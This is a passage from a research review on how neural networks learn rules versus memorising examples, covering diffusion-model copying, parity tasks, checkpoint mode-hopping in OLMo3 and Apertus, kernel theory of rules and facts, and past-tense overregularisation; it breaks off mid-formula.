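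Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, trained a generator with about half a billion weights on between 2,048 and 16,384 pictures from CIFAR10. They counted a generated picture as a copy if its distance from the nearest training picture was less than a third of its distance from the second nearest. At first the loss fell equally on training and held-out pictures. Then the two losses separated and copies began to appear. By the end, 1% of the pictures generated after training on the largest set were copies, compared with 100% for the smaller sets. With 16,384 training pictures, stopping when the losses separated gave no copies and the best score for quality and variety.

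A related experiment with photographs of faces gives more direct evidence. The researchers trained two generators on separate sets of 2,048 faces, with no pictures in common, and started both from the same noise. For a long time during training, the generators produced nearly identical faces, so they must have learned about faces in general by then. Once they began to memorise, their outputs diverged, and each generator's faces became more like those in its own training set.

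Doubling the dataset roughly doubled the time before copying started, and Favero and colleagues found the same proportionality in a diffusion model for text. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) also measured when good pictures first appear. Their four-million-weight network took about 100,000 steps to produce good faces, whatever the size of the dataset. Copying began after about 300 steps per training picture, or roughly 300,000 steps for 1,000 faces and three million for 10,000. Widening the network shortened both times in the same proportion. Above a certain dataset size, which depends on the network, copying never starts, because the network cannot represent that much detail.

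Larger datasets delay copying even when each picture is repeated as often as in a smaller dataset. Bonnaire and colleagues tested this by using the whole dataset at every step, so that after a given number of steps, every network had been trained on each of its pictures the same number of times. The more frequent repetition of pictures in small datasets therefore does not fully explain why copying starts earlier there.

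Gradient averaging suggests a simpler reason. In the batch of 90 regular examples and ten exceptions, the average push was 0.45 in the common direction and 0.01 in each exception's direction. In a batch of 1,000 with the same proportions, the common push is still 0.45, but each exception's push is only 0.001. The network would learn the rule as fast as before but take ten times as long to store any one exception. Favero and colleagues derived a similar result for kernel regression, a simplified form of learning that mathematicians can solve exactly. In that setting, the time to learn the general structure does not depend on dataset size, while the time to fit the fine detail around individual examples grows at least in proportion to dataset size.

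But a rule can take a long time to learn. Favero and colleagues also trained a diffusion model on strings from an artificial grammar, in which random rules repeatedly expand each symbol into several others, forming a tree. The model learned the lowest-level rules, which link neighbouring symbols, before the deeper ones. With a moderate amount of data, it had learned only the lowest levels when it began copying training strings. With more data, it learned the whole grammar before it began copying.

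### Parity images

*The two clocks and the innovation window* (Wang, Finn and Liu, 2026) separated the difficulty of the rule from the size of the dataset. Each picture had 36 black or white pixels, divided into groups that each had to contain an even number of black pixels. In a group of three, any two pixels determine the third. Larger groups make the rule harder to learn, because checking whether a group obeys it requires every pixel in the group. With groups of three there are about 16.8 million legal pictures, so a generator that had learned the rule would almost never reproduce one of its 4,096 training pictures by chance.

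The researchers recorded when more than 90% of generated pictures first obeyed the rule, and when more than 10% were exact copies of training pictures. With 4,096 training pictures, networks learned the rule in about 1,000 steps for groups of two, 10,000 for groups of three and 100,000 for groups of four. They learned it unreliably for groups of six, and none learned it for groups of nine or more within a million steps. The time until copies exceeded 10% hardly depended on the rule. It grew slightly faster than the number of training pictures, N, and was about 35 × N^1.14 steps, or roughly 460,000 steps for 4,096 pictures.

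These two times explain when the networks failed. Networks trained on 1,024 or 2,048 pictures with groups of six began copying before they had found the rule, and they never found it. With larger datasets, copying started later, so the networks had time to find the rule. Wang and colleagues use the term "innovation window" for the interval in which a network produces legal pictures that are not copies.

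It is less certain that the networks learned parity itself. There are only 32 legal ways to fill a group of six, and 4,096 pictures contain 24,576 such groups, so the training data almost certainly included every legal one. A network that had stored the legal groups and combined them freely would have produced the same results. Wang and colleagues found little evidence of new legal groups, and describe the novelty as recombination. The test can show whether a network copies whole pictures, but for the rules that networks managed to learn, it cannot distinguish calculating parity from using a short list.

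Networks learned to produce pictures with a fixed total number of black pixels about as quickly as they learned parity in groups of two, even though the fixed total links all 36 pixels. The number of pixels involved is therefore not what makes a rule hard. A total can build up pixel by pixel, whereas parity depends on the product of all the pixels in a group.

Transformers that generate the pixels one at a time, as language models do with words, also learned the easier parity rules first and copied later, but they did both sooner. For these transformers, the fitted formula gives a copying time of about 7,000 steps with 4,096 pictures.

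### Small language models on artificial grammars

*Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, September 2026) found the same order in small language models. The study used an invented language of 60 words, ten in each of six categories (A to E and U). Every string had one word from each of A to E, in that order, plus a U word at the beginning or the end. The models trained on half of the 100,000 possible ABCDE combinations, and the test strings came from the other half.

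In this language we can calculate exactly how well a model can do without memorising. If a model gives a string probability p, the string has −log₂ p bits of information for that model. Someone who knew nothing about the language would need 35.44 bits per string. Someone who knew the grammar perfectly, but not which strings were in the training data, would need 20.93: one bit for the position of U and about 3.3 for each of the six words. If a model needs fewer than 20.93 bits per string for its training data, it must have stored information about those particular strings.

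Early in training, the figures for training strings and unseen strings fell together to about 20.93 bits. They stayed there in the smallest model, but in the larger ones the figure for training strings then fell further while the figure for unseen strings rose, most strongly in the largest model. By the end, the largest model gave almost every sampled training string a higher probability than the unseen strings. Morris and colleagues had proposed that language models start to generalise only when their capacity is full. This result suggests the opposite, at least for data with a strong rule and models this small.

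The researchers also studied how the rule disappears. In a second artificial language, words of category M always came before words of category N, and P words before Q words. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, which is a point in space, and the researchers tested points between the M words and the P words that belonged to no word. After a few hundred training steps, the model predicted an N word from points near the M words and a Q word from points near the P words, with a smooth transition in between. In the largest model, this structure later broke down. Eventually the model no longer predicted an N word even from the centre of the M words. It still usually predicted one after actual M words, so it had kept what it had learned about those words but lost the general pattern.

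These models were trained without weight decay and with many passes over the same data (about 128 in the 60-word language and 4,000 in the other). Training with a single pass over a far larger dataset might never reach the late phase.

### Why the order differs

In modular addition, a network can quickly memorise a few thousand answers, each a single number, but it builds the trigonometric procedure slowly. A network trained on photographs of faces instead learns what the faces have in common before it memorises particular pictures. Bonnaire and colleagues point out that this common structure is smooth, and that networks tend to learn smooth functions first. Copying a particular picture requires a sharp correction close to that picture, which takes much longer to learn.

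What a system has learned by the end of training depends on whether the rule fits the training data as well as memorisation does. In modular addition it does, because the rule gives the right answer to every question, including those in the training data. A network can switch to the rule without losing accuracy, and weight decay favours the switch. An image generator that has learned only the rule, however, must spread its outputs over all the legal pictures, so its training loss is higher than that of a generator that concentrates its outputs on the training pictures. Further training therefore moves a generator from the rule, which it learned first, towards copying.

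The results on hard parity rules partly support this. With groups of nine or more, the networks memorised first, as in grokking, but made no late jump, which shows that early memorisation is not always followed by grokking. These networks had no weight decay, their training loss favoured copying, and large parity rules are hard to learn anyway, so the experiment does not show which of these prevented the jump.

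| | Modular addition | Image generators and small language models |
|---|---|---|
| Learned first | stored answers | the rule, if it is easy enough |
| Favoured by long training | the rule, above the critical dataset size | stored examples |
| Effect of more data | makes memorising more expensive | delays memorising |

### Switching in large language models

Pre-training is the long initial phase in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. Developers save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, during this phase. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the checkpoints of OLMo3 (7 and 32 billion weights) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion), two model families whose developers publish both the data and the checkpoints. In each of the six tests they used, a surface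 pattern leads to one answer and the actual task leads to another.

| Test | What the model sees | Surface answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped answers | Texts with swapped labels, such as film reviews in which praise counts as negative | the usual label | the swapped label |
| Repetitive answers | Solved problems that all happen to have the same answer, then a new problem | the same answer again | the new problem's own answer |
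| Successive answers | Solved problems whose answers run 1, 2, 3 and so on, then a new problem | the next number in the series | the new problem's own answer |
| Truthy answers | Plainly true or false claims, then a surprising truth or a common misconception | what sounds true | what is true |
| Intuitive answers | A bat and a ball cost $1.10 and the bat costs $1.00 more; the price of the ball? | $0.10 | $0.05 |
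| Multi-hop persona | 90 to 102 unremarkable facts about an unnamed historical figure, then questions about other facts | an answer unconnected with the figure | the figure's name, or the name of his doctor |

Accuracy rose and fell sharply during pre-training. On the successive sums, OLMo3-32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Similar reversals occurred in the other tests and in the Apertus models, and they continued after trillions of tokens. Wen and colleagues call this mode-hopping. The smaller models more often gave the surface answer throughout. OLMo3-7B, for instance, stayed near 0% on a letter-counting version of the repetitive test for all of pre-training. Larger models gave the correct answer more often and switched between the two answers mainly on harder tasks.

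Some of the swings look larger than they are because they come from a small test. When OLMo3-32B was given the facts about Hitler, it named him about 90% of the time from two trillion training tokens onwards, but its accuracy on the less direct questions moved between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next. That test has only five questions for each figure, so a change on a single question can shift the score by 20 points. The arithmetic test has 494 questions, so a small sample cannot explain why its score fell to zero.

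Wen and colleagues considered several mundane explanations for the swings. Scores on ten standard datasets were stable, whereas they should have fluctuated too if the checkpoints were simply erratic. Because a small change in probability can turn many right answers into wrong ones at once, they also tracked the difference in probability between the correct and the incorrect answer, and it swung as well. Lack of training does not explain the swings, since the models had seen between 9 and 90 times the amount of data that a common rule recommends for their size. A change in the type of data does not explain them either, because the developers had shuffled the data randomly.

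Jitter in the weights between single training steps does not explain the swings. One further step hardly changed the answers, even when it was very large, and averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them. However, about 20 billion tokens separate the checkpoints in the 81%, 0%, 81.7% sequence, and the single-step test would not detect a slower drift over many steps.

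The switching is apparently tied to particular patterns in particular material, although the word "mode" suggests that the whole model changes at once. Two collections of film reviews with flipped labels should require the same skill, yet the paper reports a correlation of only 0.43 between their scores across checkpoints. The correlation between sentiment and topic tests was close to zero. Scores on different paraphrases of one collection did rise and fall together, and scores on different datasets were more closely related in the larger models.

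Gradient alignment did not reliably identify the good checkpoints. Closer alignment between the gradients of different test examples went with better or worse answers, depending on the layer and the dataset. The measure did not distinguish gradients that agreed from gradients that conflicted, so it did not test Chatterjee and Zielinski's α.

### Choosing checkpoints and data

Scores on these artificial tests seem to be related to how well a model performs after further training. Wen and colleagues chose two OLMo3-32B checkpoints, one at 4.5 trillion tokens that did well across the tests and one at 4.9 trillion that did badly, and gave both the same further training on mathematics. The earlier checkpoint then scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. After general training that included 1,000 safety examples, the earlier checkpoint also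 scored higher, 53% against 21%, on resistance to attacks in which someone writes the opening of a harmful reply for the model to continue. It also did better than the final checkpoint of pre-training. The researchers tried a few more checkpoints near these two and found none better, but this is too few to show how well the tests predict later performance in general.

The effect of fine-tuning also depended on the checkpoint. The same fine-tuning on insecure code made some checkpoints more likely to choose harmful answers to unrelated questions, and others slightly less likely.

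In the last experiment, the researchers selected training data from stretches of the original run where the successive-sums score had risen and from stretches where it had fallen. They continued pre-training one OLMo3-32B checkpoint separately on each set, and on randomly selected data for comparison. The score kept switching with the random data, but stayed high with data from the rising stretches and low with data from the falling ones. This is the best evidence that the recent training data cause the switching. Wen and colleagues describe it as preliminary, and they selected the data using the same test that they used to judge the outcome, so it remains unknown whether such data would help with other rules.

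They also propose that circuits for surface patterns form early, that circuits for the actual task compete with them for limited capacity, and that the data in each stretch of training determine which ones prevail. Experiments support the influence of the data, at least for one test, and the advantage of larger models fits the explanation. The competition is conjecture, since no experiment identified the circuits or measured how much capacity they occupied.

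The results from small language models trained on artificial grammars do not settle the question. Those models lost their rule gradually, after many passes over the same strings, and the larger ones lost more of it. In OLMo3 the changes were abrupt and reversible, and the larger model did better. The two studies also measured different failures. The small models came to favour strings from their training data, whereas a model that continues the series 1, 2, 3 is following a surface pattern in its prompt.

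Huang and colleagues provide more direct evidence that memorisation can interfere with learning a rule. When they trained networks on modular addition together with a task that required only memorisation, accuracy on new sums stayed near zero until the networks were about 1,570 times as large as those that could learn addition alone. Competition between the tasks kept the smaller networks from learning the rule at all, whereas OLMo3-32B lost its correct answers and recovered them within 40 billion tokens.

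## How one network stores a rule and its exceptions

Memorisation can interfere with learning a rule, but forming the past tense of English verbs requires both. A speaker needs the "-ed" rule to handle new verbs and must memorise exceptions such as "went". Memorised exceptions can even improve answers to new cases, so a network that kept only the rule would not always generalise best.

### Why storing exceptions can help

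Feldman's 2019 paper, which also defined memorisation, argued that memorising rare examples can improve accuracy on new cases. Many datasets have a long tail, meaning that a few kinds of example are common and many others are rare. In an invented example, 2,000 rare species of bird each account for one bird photograph in 10,000. A training set of 10,000 photographs would then contain exactly one picture each of about 736 of these species. A learner can label such a picture correctly only by memorising it, since no other training picture shows the species. These species also make up about 7.4% of all future photographs, so a learner that ignores one-off examples may lose about seven percentage points of accuracy on new photographs.

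The learner cannot tell which one-off pictures are useful. An odd picture might show a rare species, a freak that will never recur, or a common bird with the wrong label. Storing a freak does little harm, whereas ignoring a rare species causes errors later, so it is better to store them all. The size of the benefit depends on how common each rare species is. If 200,000 species shared the same fifth of the photographs, the training set would contain about 1,980 one-off pictures, but their species would make up only 0.2% of future photographs.

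Evidence from language is two decades older. Daelemans, van den Bosch and Zavrel, in *Forgetting Exceptions is Harmful in Language Learning* (1998), used a program that stores every training example and gives a new case the label of the most similar stored one. They tested it on four tasks: pronouncing written words, labelling parts of speech, finding simple noun phrases, and deciding whether a prepositional phrase belongs to the verb (as in "pour cash into funds") or the noun (as in "caused swings in prices"). Deleting the least typical examples, or those that were poor guides to the labels of similar cases, tended to lower accuracy on new cases.

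Daelemans and colleagues found that deleting exceptions made their program generalise less well, contrary to the usual view in machine learning. Their explanation was that exceptions in language tend to come in small groups, or "pockets", so a stored exception helps with new members of its group, as "sang" helps with "rang". The program had no rule to fall back on, which may have made it unusually sensitive to deletions. However, decision trees, which do generalise from their examples, often did worse than the program that stored everything, and the researchers linked the loss to how far a tree abstracted away from exceptions.

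### A scale from regular to exceptional

"Sang" is less regular than "walked" and less exceptional than "went". Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, proposed a consistency score that places every example on such a scale. It measures how easily a model can get an example right after training only on others:

C(x, y) = average over n of Pr[a model trained on n other examples answers y to x]

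Regular examples score high because even a small training set contains enough similar cases to predict them, while exceptions score low because even a large training set does not. In the table of sums, if the learner adds, 23 + 14 = 37 would score high and 12 + 7 = 21 would score zero.

Computing the score directly for the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10 would require more than two trillion models, since each picture needs many models at every size of training set. Jiang and colleagues reduced this to 2,000 models per size by using only a range of sizes, from 10% to 90% of the data, and testing each model on all the pictures it had not been trained on. For each picture and size, they calculated the share of models not trained on that picture that labelled it correctly, then averaged the shares over the sizes. ImageNet still required too much computation, so there they used only one size,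 training 2,000 models on random 70% subsets.

The highest-scoring ImageNet pictures were typically close-ups with the object in the centre. The lowest-ranked CIFAR pictures had apparently wrong labels, were ambiguous, or showed something unusual, such as a burning forest or a fallen bottle. Models did worse than guessing on some of these, even when trained on 90% of the data, because the regular cases led them to a wrong answer.

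If a network fits all its training data, an example's memorisation score is 1 minus its consistency score at that dataset size, so neither measure can separate a mistake from a genuine exception. The consistency score agrees with Chatterjee and Zielinski's finding that networks learn some pictures reliably early. How early a network learned a picture during ordinary training predicted the picture's consistency score well, even though that score comes from models that never trained on the picture.

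### The Rules-and-Facts model

*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) describes a mathematical setting in which a learner must learn a rule and its exceptions together. Each example x is a list of d random numbers with a label of +1 or −1. Under the rule, the label is the sign of the dot product w⋆ · x, where w⋆ is a hidden list of weights called the teacher. An example gets the teacher's label with probability 1 − ε. Otherwise it gets a label chosen by coin toss, and the researchers call it a fact because its label, like the name of France's capital, does not follow from a rule. The learner receives the examples and their labels but is not told the teacher's weights or which examples are facts.

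The memorisation error is the share of facts in the training data that the trained model labels wrongly. The generalisation error is the probability that the model and the teacher label a new example differently. A model that learned the teacher's rule exactly and memorised no facts would have a generalisation error of zero and a memorisation error of about 50%, because about half of the facts' random labels match the teacher's by chance.

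For the same reason, the learner cannot distinguish the facts from label noise. The training data look the same as if the teacher had labelled everything and someone had then flipped a random share ε/2 of the labels, or one in 20 when ε is 0.1. But the evaluator keeps the list of facts and requires the model to reproduce the flipped labels.

This requirement also separates the model from earlier work on benign overfitting, in which a model fits all its training labels, including the noise, and still does well on new cases. In that work, the fitted noise is harmless at best, and the same kind of model could do better on new cases by fitting less of it. Farné and colleagues asked when a single trained model can have both the lowest generalisation error and perfect recall.

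### Shared slope and private storage

The simplest learner in the study, a linear perceptron, has one weight per input number. It cannot reach a reasonably low error on both the rule and the exceptions, because weights that match the teacher's carry no information about labels chosen by coin toss.

Kernel methods have more room. They compare a new example with every training example and add up the results:

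f(x) = w₁K(x, x₁) + … + wₙK(x, xₙ)

Training sets the weights w₁, …, wₙ, while the kernel K is a fixed measure of similarity. In this theory, K depends only on the overlap ρ = x · x′/d between two examples. When d is large, ρ is about 1 for an example compared with itself and close to 0 for two different examples, typically about 0.01 in size if d is 10,000. Only the kernel's behaviour near these two values matters, and two quantities capture it:

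μ₁² = K′(0)

μ⋆² = K(1) − K(0) − K′(0)

The slope at zero, μ₁², determines how much each training example influences the model's answers to other examples through its small overlaps with them. Because the teacher's rule is linear, these small influences can add up to an estimate of that rule. The storage term, μ⋆², is the extra similarity that an example has only with itself. It lets the model correct its answer on one training example while barely changing its answers on the others.

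For the kernel K(ρ) = ρ + ρ², both quantities equal 1. When an example is compared with itself, each term contributes 1. When it is compared with a different example and their overlap is 0.01, the linear term contributes 0.01 but the squared term only 0.0001. The linear term acts like the shared directions in Chatterjee's account of gradients, and the squared term like the private ones. A linear perceptron corresponds to K(ρ) = ρ, which has no term that acts like the private directions.

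Farné and colleagues calculated the errors for ε = 0.1 and about 2.2 training examples per input number. With so few examples, no method can identify the teacher exactly, and the best attainable generalisation error is 0.2008. The table gives the lowest generalisation error each learner reached with two common loss functions. Square loss penalises any distance from the correct +1 or −1, while hinge loss penalises only answers that are wrong or right by too small a margin. The two kernels correspond to infinitely wide networks with a random, fixed first layer. In one network each neuron applies erf to its input, and in the other it applies ReLU.

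| Learner | Slope μ₁² | Storage μ⋆² | Lowest error, square loss | Lowest error, hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear perceptron | 1 | 0 | 0.2084 | 0.2094 |
| erf kernel | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.2084 | 0.2068 |
| ReLU kernel | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.2084 | 0.2031 |

The three learners hardly differ on the rule alone, but they differ much more in how many facts they can recall at a similar level of accuracy. The ReLU kernel can fit the random labels almost perfectly while keeping its generalisation error low. The erf kernel, which has much less storage relative to its slope, cannot do both well.

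### How regularisation trades recall for the rule

Training penalises large weights, as in weight decay, with strength λ. When λ is close to zero, any kernel with some storage recalls every fact, however many there are. Raising λ penalises private corrections more heavily, so recall gets worse. Accuracy on the rule often improves at first, because flipped labels have less influence, and then declines when the penalty becomes too strong. Developers commonly choose λ by testing on new cases, which can discard facts without the loss showing in the test score.

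With square loss, the best penalty for learning the rule is

λ = μ₁² · (π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1) − μ⋆²

or effectively zero if the formula gives a negative number. When ε is 0.1, the expression in brackets is about 0.94. The ReLU kernel then needs a λ of about 0.14, which costs it some recall. A kernel whose storage is 0.94 times its slope needs no penalty, so it reaches the lowest error available to any of these kernels with square loss and still recalls every fact.

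Storage need not worsen generalisation in this case, because the formula only requires the sum of λ and μ⋆² to reach a certain value. For new cases, storage acts as a penalty, since a model that can fit an odd label with a correction specific to that example does not have to distort its estimate of the rule. A kernel with too much storage still recalls everything but learns the rule less well. The best ratio of storage to slope depends on the data, and is about 5.3 when half the labels are facts. With hinge loss, no kernel exactly achieves both the lowest generalisation error and the best recall.

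Kernel methods with square loss eventually need four times as many examples to halve their generalisation error, whereas the best attainable procedure needs only twice as many. Memorising the facts does not cause this slower learning, because the rate is the same for every value of λ. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network can learn at the faster rate and also recall the facts.

### Cats, dogs and randomly labelled cars

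The theory assumes random inputs and a linear rule, so the researchers also built a version from CIFAR-10 pictures. The rule was to label cats +1 and dogs −1, and the facts were pictures of cars, each with a random label. Fixed kernels again showed a conflict between recall and the rule, as the kernel width that worked best with almost no penalty differed from the one that worked best with a tuned penalty. But the theory's numerical predictions failed on these pictures, because two kernels with the same slope and storage did not perform identically as it predicted.

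Another experiment tested networks that learn their own features. The training set had 6,144 pictures, of which 1,228 were randomly labelled cars. Farné and colleagues trained convolutional networks, a standard type for images, with two and four layers and about 2.7 million weights each. They trained these networks without a penalty, then froze every layer except the last and refitted that layer with many different penalties. Each refit has an exact solution.

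In the two-layer network with random features, the final layer that classified new cats and dogs most accurately got a substantial fraction of the car labels wrong. Learned features improved both accuracy on new cats and dogs and recall of the car labels, but some trade-off between the two remained. The four-layer network had no such trade-off, and the final layer with the lowest test error still labelled every car correctly.

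This result is encouraging but narrow. All the facts were cars and the rule applied only to cats and dogs, so a network could tell facts from regular cases by what was in the picture. Nothing in the word "go" shows that it is irregular. The runs also used a single set of random labels, and the researchers do not claim that depth alone caused the improvement, since the networks differed in other ways. When they instead retrained whole networks with each penalty, they found a similar pattern, but several runs reached their time limit before training had settled.

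### Separate neurons for corrupted sums

Modular addition is a convenient task for finding where a network stores exceptions, because researchers know what the weights of an adding network should look like. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained networks with a single layer of 500 hidden neurons to add modulo 97. In their main example, they trained on half of the 9,409 possible sums and replaced 35% of the training answers with random numbers. Without regularisation, the network fitted nearly all the training answers, right and wrong, and also got nearly all the unseen sums right.

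The neurons that add have weights that rise and fall in a regular wave as the input number goes from 0 to 96. To detect such waves, the researchers split each neuron's weights into frequencies with amplitudes a₁, a₂, … and computed

IPR = (a₁⁴ + a₂⁴ + …) / (a₁² + a₂² + …)²

This inverse participation ratio is high when one frequency dominates and falls to 1/97 when all contribute equally. The neurons formed two groups, one with high values and one with low.

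To find out what each group did, Doshi and colleagues removed neurons one at a time. When they removed the least wave-like neurons first, the network stopped reproducing the corrupted answers but largely kept its accuracy on correct training sums and on unseen ones. Removing the most wave-like first lowered accuracy on unseen sums, while the network's ability to reproduce the corrupted answers remained largely intact.

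Regularisation reduced memorisation. With moderate weight decay, training accuracy settled near 65%, the share of uncorrupted answers, while accuracy on unseen sums was about 100%. For questions with corrupted answers, the network gave the true sums, which it had never received in training. Weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches neurons off during training, left almost no memorising neurons. Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's output, left them in place but reduced their influence. These results agree with the Rules-and-Facts theory that regularisation can remove exceptions.

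The clean separation may not hold for every network design. Small transformers and deeper networks also developed wave-like input weights, and stronger weight decay again favoured the rule. But dropout mostly left these networks unable to do either task well, and batch normalisation did not stop them from memorising. The neuron-removal tests covered only the simpler network.

### Wrong sums stored by adjusting the adding neurons

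*Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) found a different arrangement in a four-layer transformer trained on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers. Of these sums, 5% had random wrong answers that differed from the right ones in every digit, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. By step 4,000, the network gave the correct answers to nearly all of these sums (5485 in this case), although the training data contained only the wrong ones. After step 5,000 it began to learn the wrong answers, and by the end of training it reproduced nearly all of them while still adding unseen numbers correctly.

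Even then, the network kept calculating the true sums. Du and colleagues converted the internal state after each layer directly into a prediction of the answer's first digit. For corrupted questions, the state partway through gave the true digit about 50% of the time and the memorised wrong one about 10% of the time. One layer later, the figures were about 0% and 100%. When the researchers supplied the correct first digit, the network completed the true sum almost perfectly, so most of the memorised error lay in the choice of that digit.

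The researchers compared individual neurons before and after the network memorised the errors. One of these errors was 3536 + 4028 = 6108. Before memorisation, the most influential neuron for this example was strongly active when a sum lay between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000. The true sum, 7564, is in the upper range. After memorisation, the neuron behaved much as before on most sums, but its activity on this one had dropped from 2.07 to 0.18, which removed support for the correct answer. The researchers call such local departures from a neuron's usual pattern "outlier heuristics".

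A result from a single neuron might not hold more widely, so the researchers also replaced the activity of whole layers with their activity from before memorisation. In the higher layers, this sharply reduced recall of the wrong answers but hardly affected performance on unseen sums. Much of the memory therefore depended on small shifts in the activity of neurons that were already doing the addition. This test locates the memory in the neurons' activity but not in particular weights, because activity in a higher layer also depends on the layers below it.

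A second task tested whether recalling memorised answers depends on the rule. A transformer learned facts such as "Adam's mentor is Drew" and "Drew has a crush on Helen", then answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" Some training questions had wrong answers. The correct answer, Helen, requires finding Drew first, but a network could link a question directly to a memorised wrong name. When Du and colleagues erased the information about Drew from the internal state, the network got worse at recalling the wrong answers, though its correct reasoning suffered more. The network had evidently used the intermediate result, Drew, as one of several cues for the memorised answer.

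### Separate storage and reuse

In both studies, researchers could remove memorised errors and leave the rule working. In the network with one hidden layer, the errors also remained when the adding neurons were lost. In the transformer, however, interfering with the reasoning weakened the memorised answers too, so their storage depended partly on the parts of the network that apply the rule.

The networks' designs may explain much of this. A network with a single hidden layer has no later layer to correct a sum, so each neuron contributes directly to the answer. A transformer can calculate the sum in its early layers and override it in later ones. The order of learning may also matter. The transformer could add before it memorised the errors, so it had a working procedure to adjust, whereas in grokking the memorised answers come first. The share of wrong answers was also seven times as high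 in the single-layer experiment. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time. Du and colleagues caution that larger models might behave differently, although a half-billion-weight model they trained from scratch on the same sums also computed the right answer before overriding it.

The two arrangements resemble the two sides of the past-tense debate, which was about whether regular and irregular verbs need separate mechanisms or can share one. Ordinary training can evidently produce either. The comparison with English verbs is incomplete, however, because all these experiments used arbitrary wrong answers. Random sums share no pattern, while "sang" and "rang" share a vowel change and keep much of the form of "sing" and "ring". A network can therefore reuse more of what it has already learned when it learns irregular verbs than when it learns corrupted sums.

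## How rules and exceptions interfere with one another

A network that stores irregular verbs partly in the same weights it uses for regular ones can make two kinds of error. It can apply the rule to an exception, as a child does when saying "goed". Learning the exceptions can also cause errors on regular verbs that the rule alone would have got right. Psychologists call "goed" an overregularisation, which is unrelated to the regularisation that favours small weights.

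### Exceptions that fall back towards the rule

Children may say "went" correctly, then switch to "goed", and later return to "went". *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning* (Sabatelli, 2026) tests whether a network does something similar when its data never change. The correct answer for each input x between 0 and 1 is sin(2πx), except between 0.55 and 0.70, where it is 0.8 higher. Sabatelli trained a small network with two hidden layers on 256 points, about 15% of them exceptions, and repeated the training from 20 random starting points.

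The offset measures how far the network's answers in the middle of the shifted stretch lie above the sine curve. An offset of 0 means the network is following the rule there, and 0.8 means it has learned the exceptions. The average offset was about 0.65 early in training, then fell to 0.43 before climbing towards 0.8. During the fall, the error on the exceptions grew several-fold while the error on the rest of the curve kept shrinking.

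The fallback was larger when exceptions were rarer. The offset dropped by about 0.5 when exceptions made up 2.5% of the data, or about six points, but hardly at all when they made up 40%. Sabatelli also applied the same shift to three other curves. Two showed a fallback, in one case from 0.768 to 0.412, but on the third the drop was only 0.005.

Sabatelli concludes that the network partly learns the exceptions early and then loses them. The shape of the curves suggests that in the early stage the network may just be giving answers close to 0, as untrained networks usually do. In the stretch where Sabatelli measured the offset, the sine curve averages about −0.70, so the exceptional answers average about 0.10. A network that answered 0 to everything would have an offset of 0.70 there without having learned anything. The same flat answer has an offset of roughly 0.7 to 0.9 on the other two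 curves with a fallback. On the curve without one, the rule averages about +0.48 in that stage, so a flat answer has an offset of −0.48 and the network must rise past the rule to reach the exceptions.

Much of the apparent early learning of the exceptions may therefore come from an initial guess that happened to lie near them. The error on the exceptions shrank at first by a factor of 1.5 to 2, but fitting a smooth line through all the data could also have caused that. Training the same network without any shifted points would show how much of the early offset comes from the initial guess, but the paper reports no such run.

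The evidence for the later stages is stronger. As the network learned the curve, its answers in the shifted stretch moved towards the rule, and training on the exceptions then moved them back. The mixture of data stayed the same throughout, so this kind of overregularisation does not require a change in what the learner hears. A one-dimensional toy model can show this, but it provides little evidence about how often networks overregularise real verbs. Its exceptions sit side by side on a line, so a network can learn them as a single bump, whereas "went" has no neighbouring exceptions of this kind.

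### Invented verbs in language models

Berko's invented words offer a way to test how widely a language model applies its past-tense rule. In the blog post *Rule or Rote?*, Blackwell gave five models made-up verbs such as "blick" and "plim" and counted how often they chose "-ed".

| Model | Invented verbs | Familiar verbs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 54% | 100% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 53% | 96% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 62% | 100% |
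| Gemma-2-2B | 58% | 98% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 76% | 100% |

The models clearly add "-ed" to some new verbs, but much less reliably than to familiar ones. Part of the gap may come from tokenisation, which splits text into pieces before the model processes it and often keeps "walked" whole while breaking an unfamiliar verb into fragments. Blackwell accepts this objection and suggests repeating the test with a model that processes text one letter at a time. The models are also small and date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages should not be assumed to hold for the much larger models of 2026.

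Blackwell then looked inside the models for the rule. Amplifying the pattern of activity that responded most clearly to "-ed" did not make the largest model produce "goed", and a random change of the same strength produced more such errors. Several other searches also failed. Blackwell then used an optimisation program to search the model's internal activity, and found a direction that produced overregularised forms every time, even for verbs not used in the search. Such a direction evidently existed all along, and the earlier searches missed it. This result does not show whether the models use that direction when nobody is interfering with them.

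### One upset in a league table

A single exception can also damage a rule. Cheng and Lippl (2026) studied this in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, using transitive inference, which is the reasoning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C. Psychologists have long taught children and animals only the neighbouring pairs in such an ordering, then tested them on the other pairs.

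Suppose a league has nine teams, A to I. The learner is told that A beats B, B beats C, and so on down to H beats I. As an exception, it is also told that F beats D, although D beats E and E beats F. These three teams form a loop, as in rock, paper, scissors, which no ranking can reproduce. The learner should memorise the loop but still infer that A beats C, that G beats I, and that any team above the loop beats any team below it.

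That last requirement is a choice, since the results do not strictly imply that C beats G. Cheng and Lippl defend it with poker, where hands can form a real loop, each likely to beat the next. In the cases they examined, carrying the ranking across a loop usually gave the right answer.

They analysed kernel models, which keep their representation of each pair fixed and learn only how to read it out. For a pair of teams j and k, such a model's score has two parts:

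score = rⱼ − rₖ + tⱼₖ

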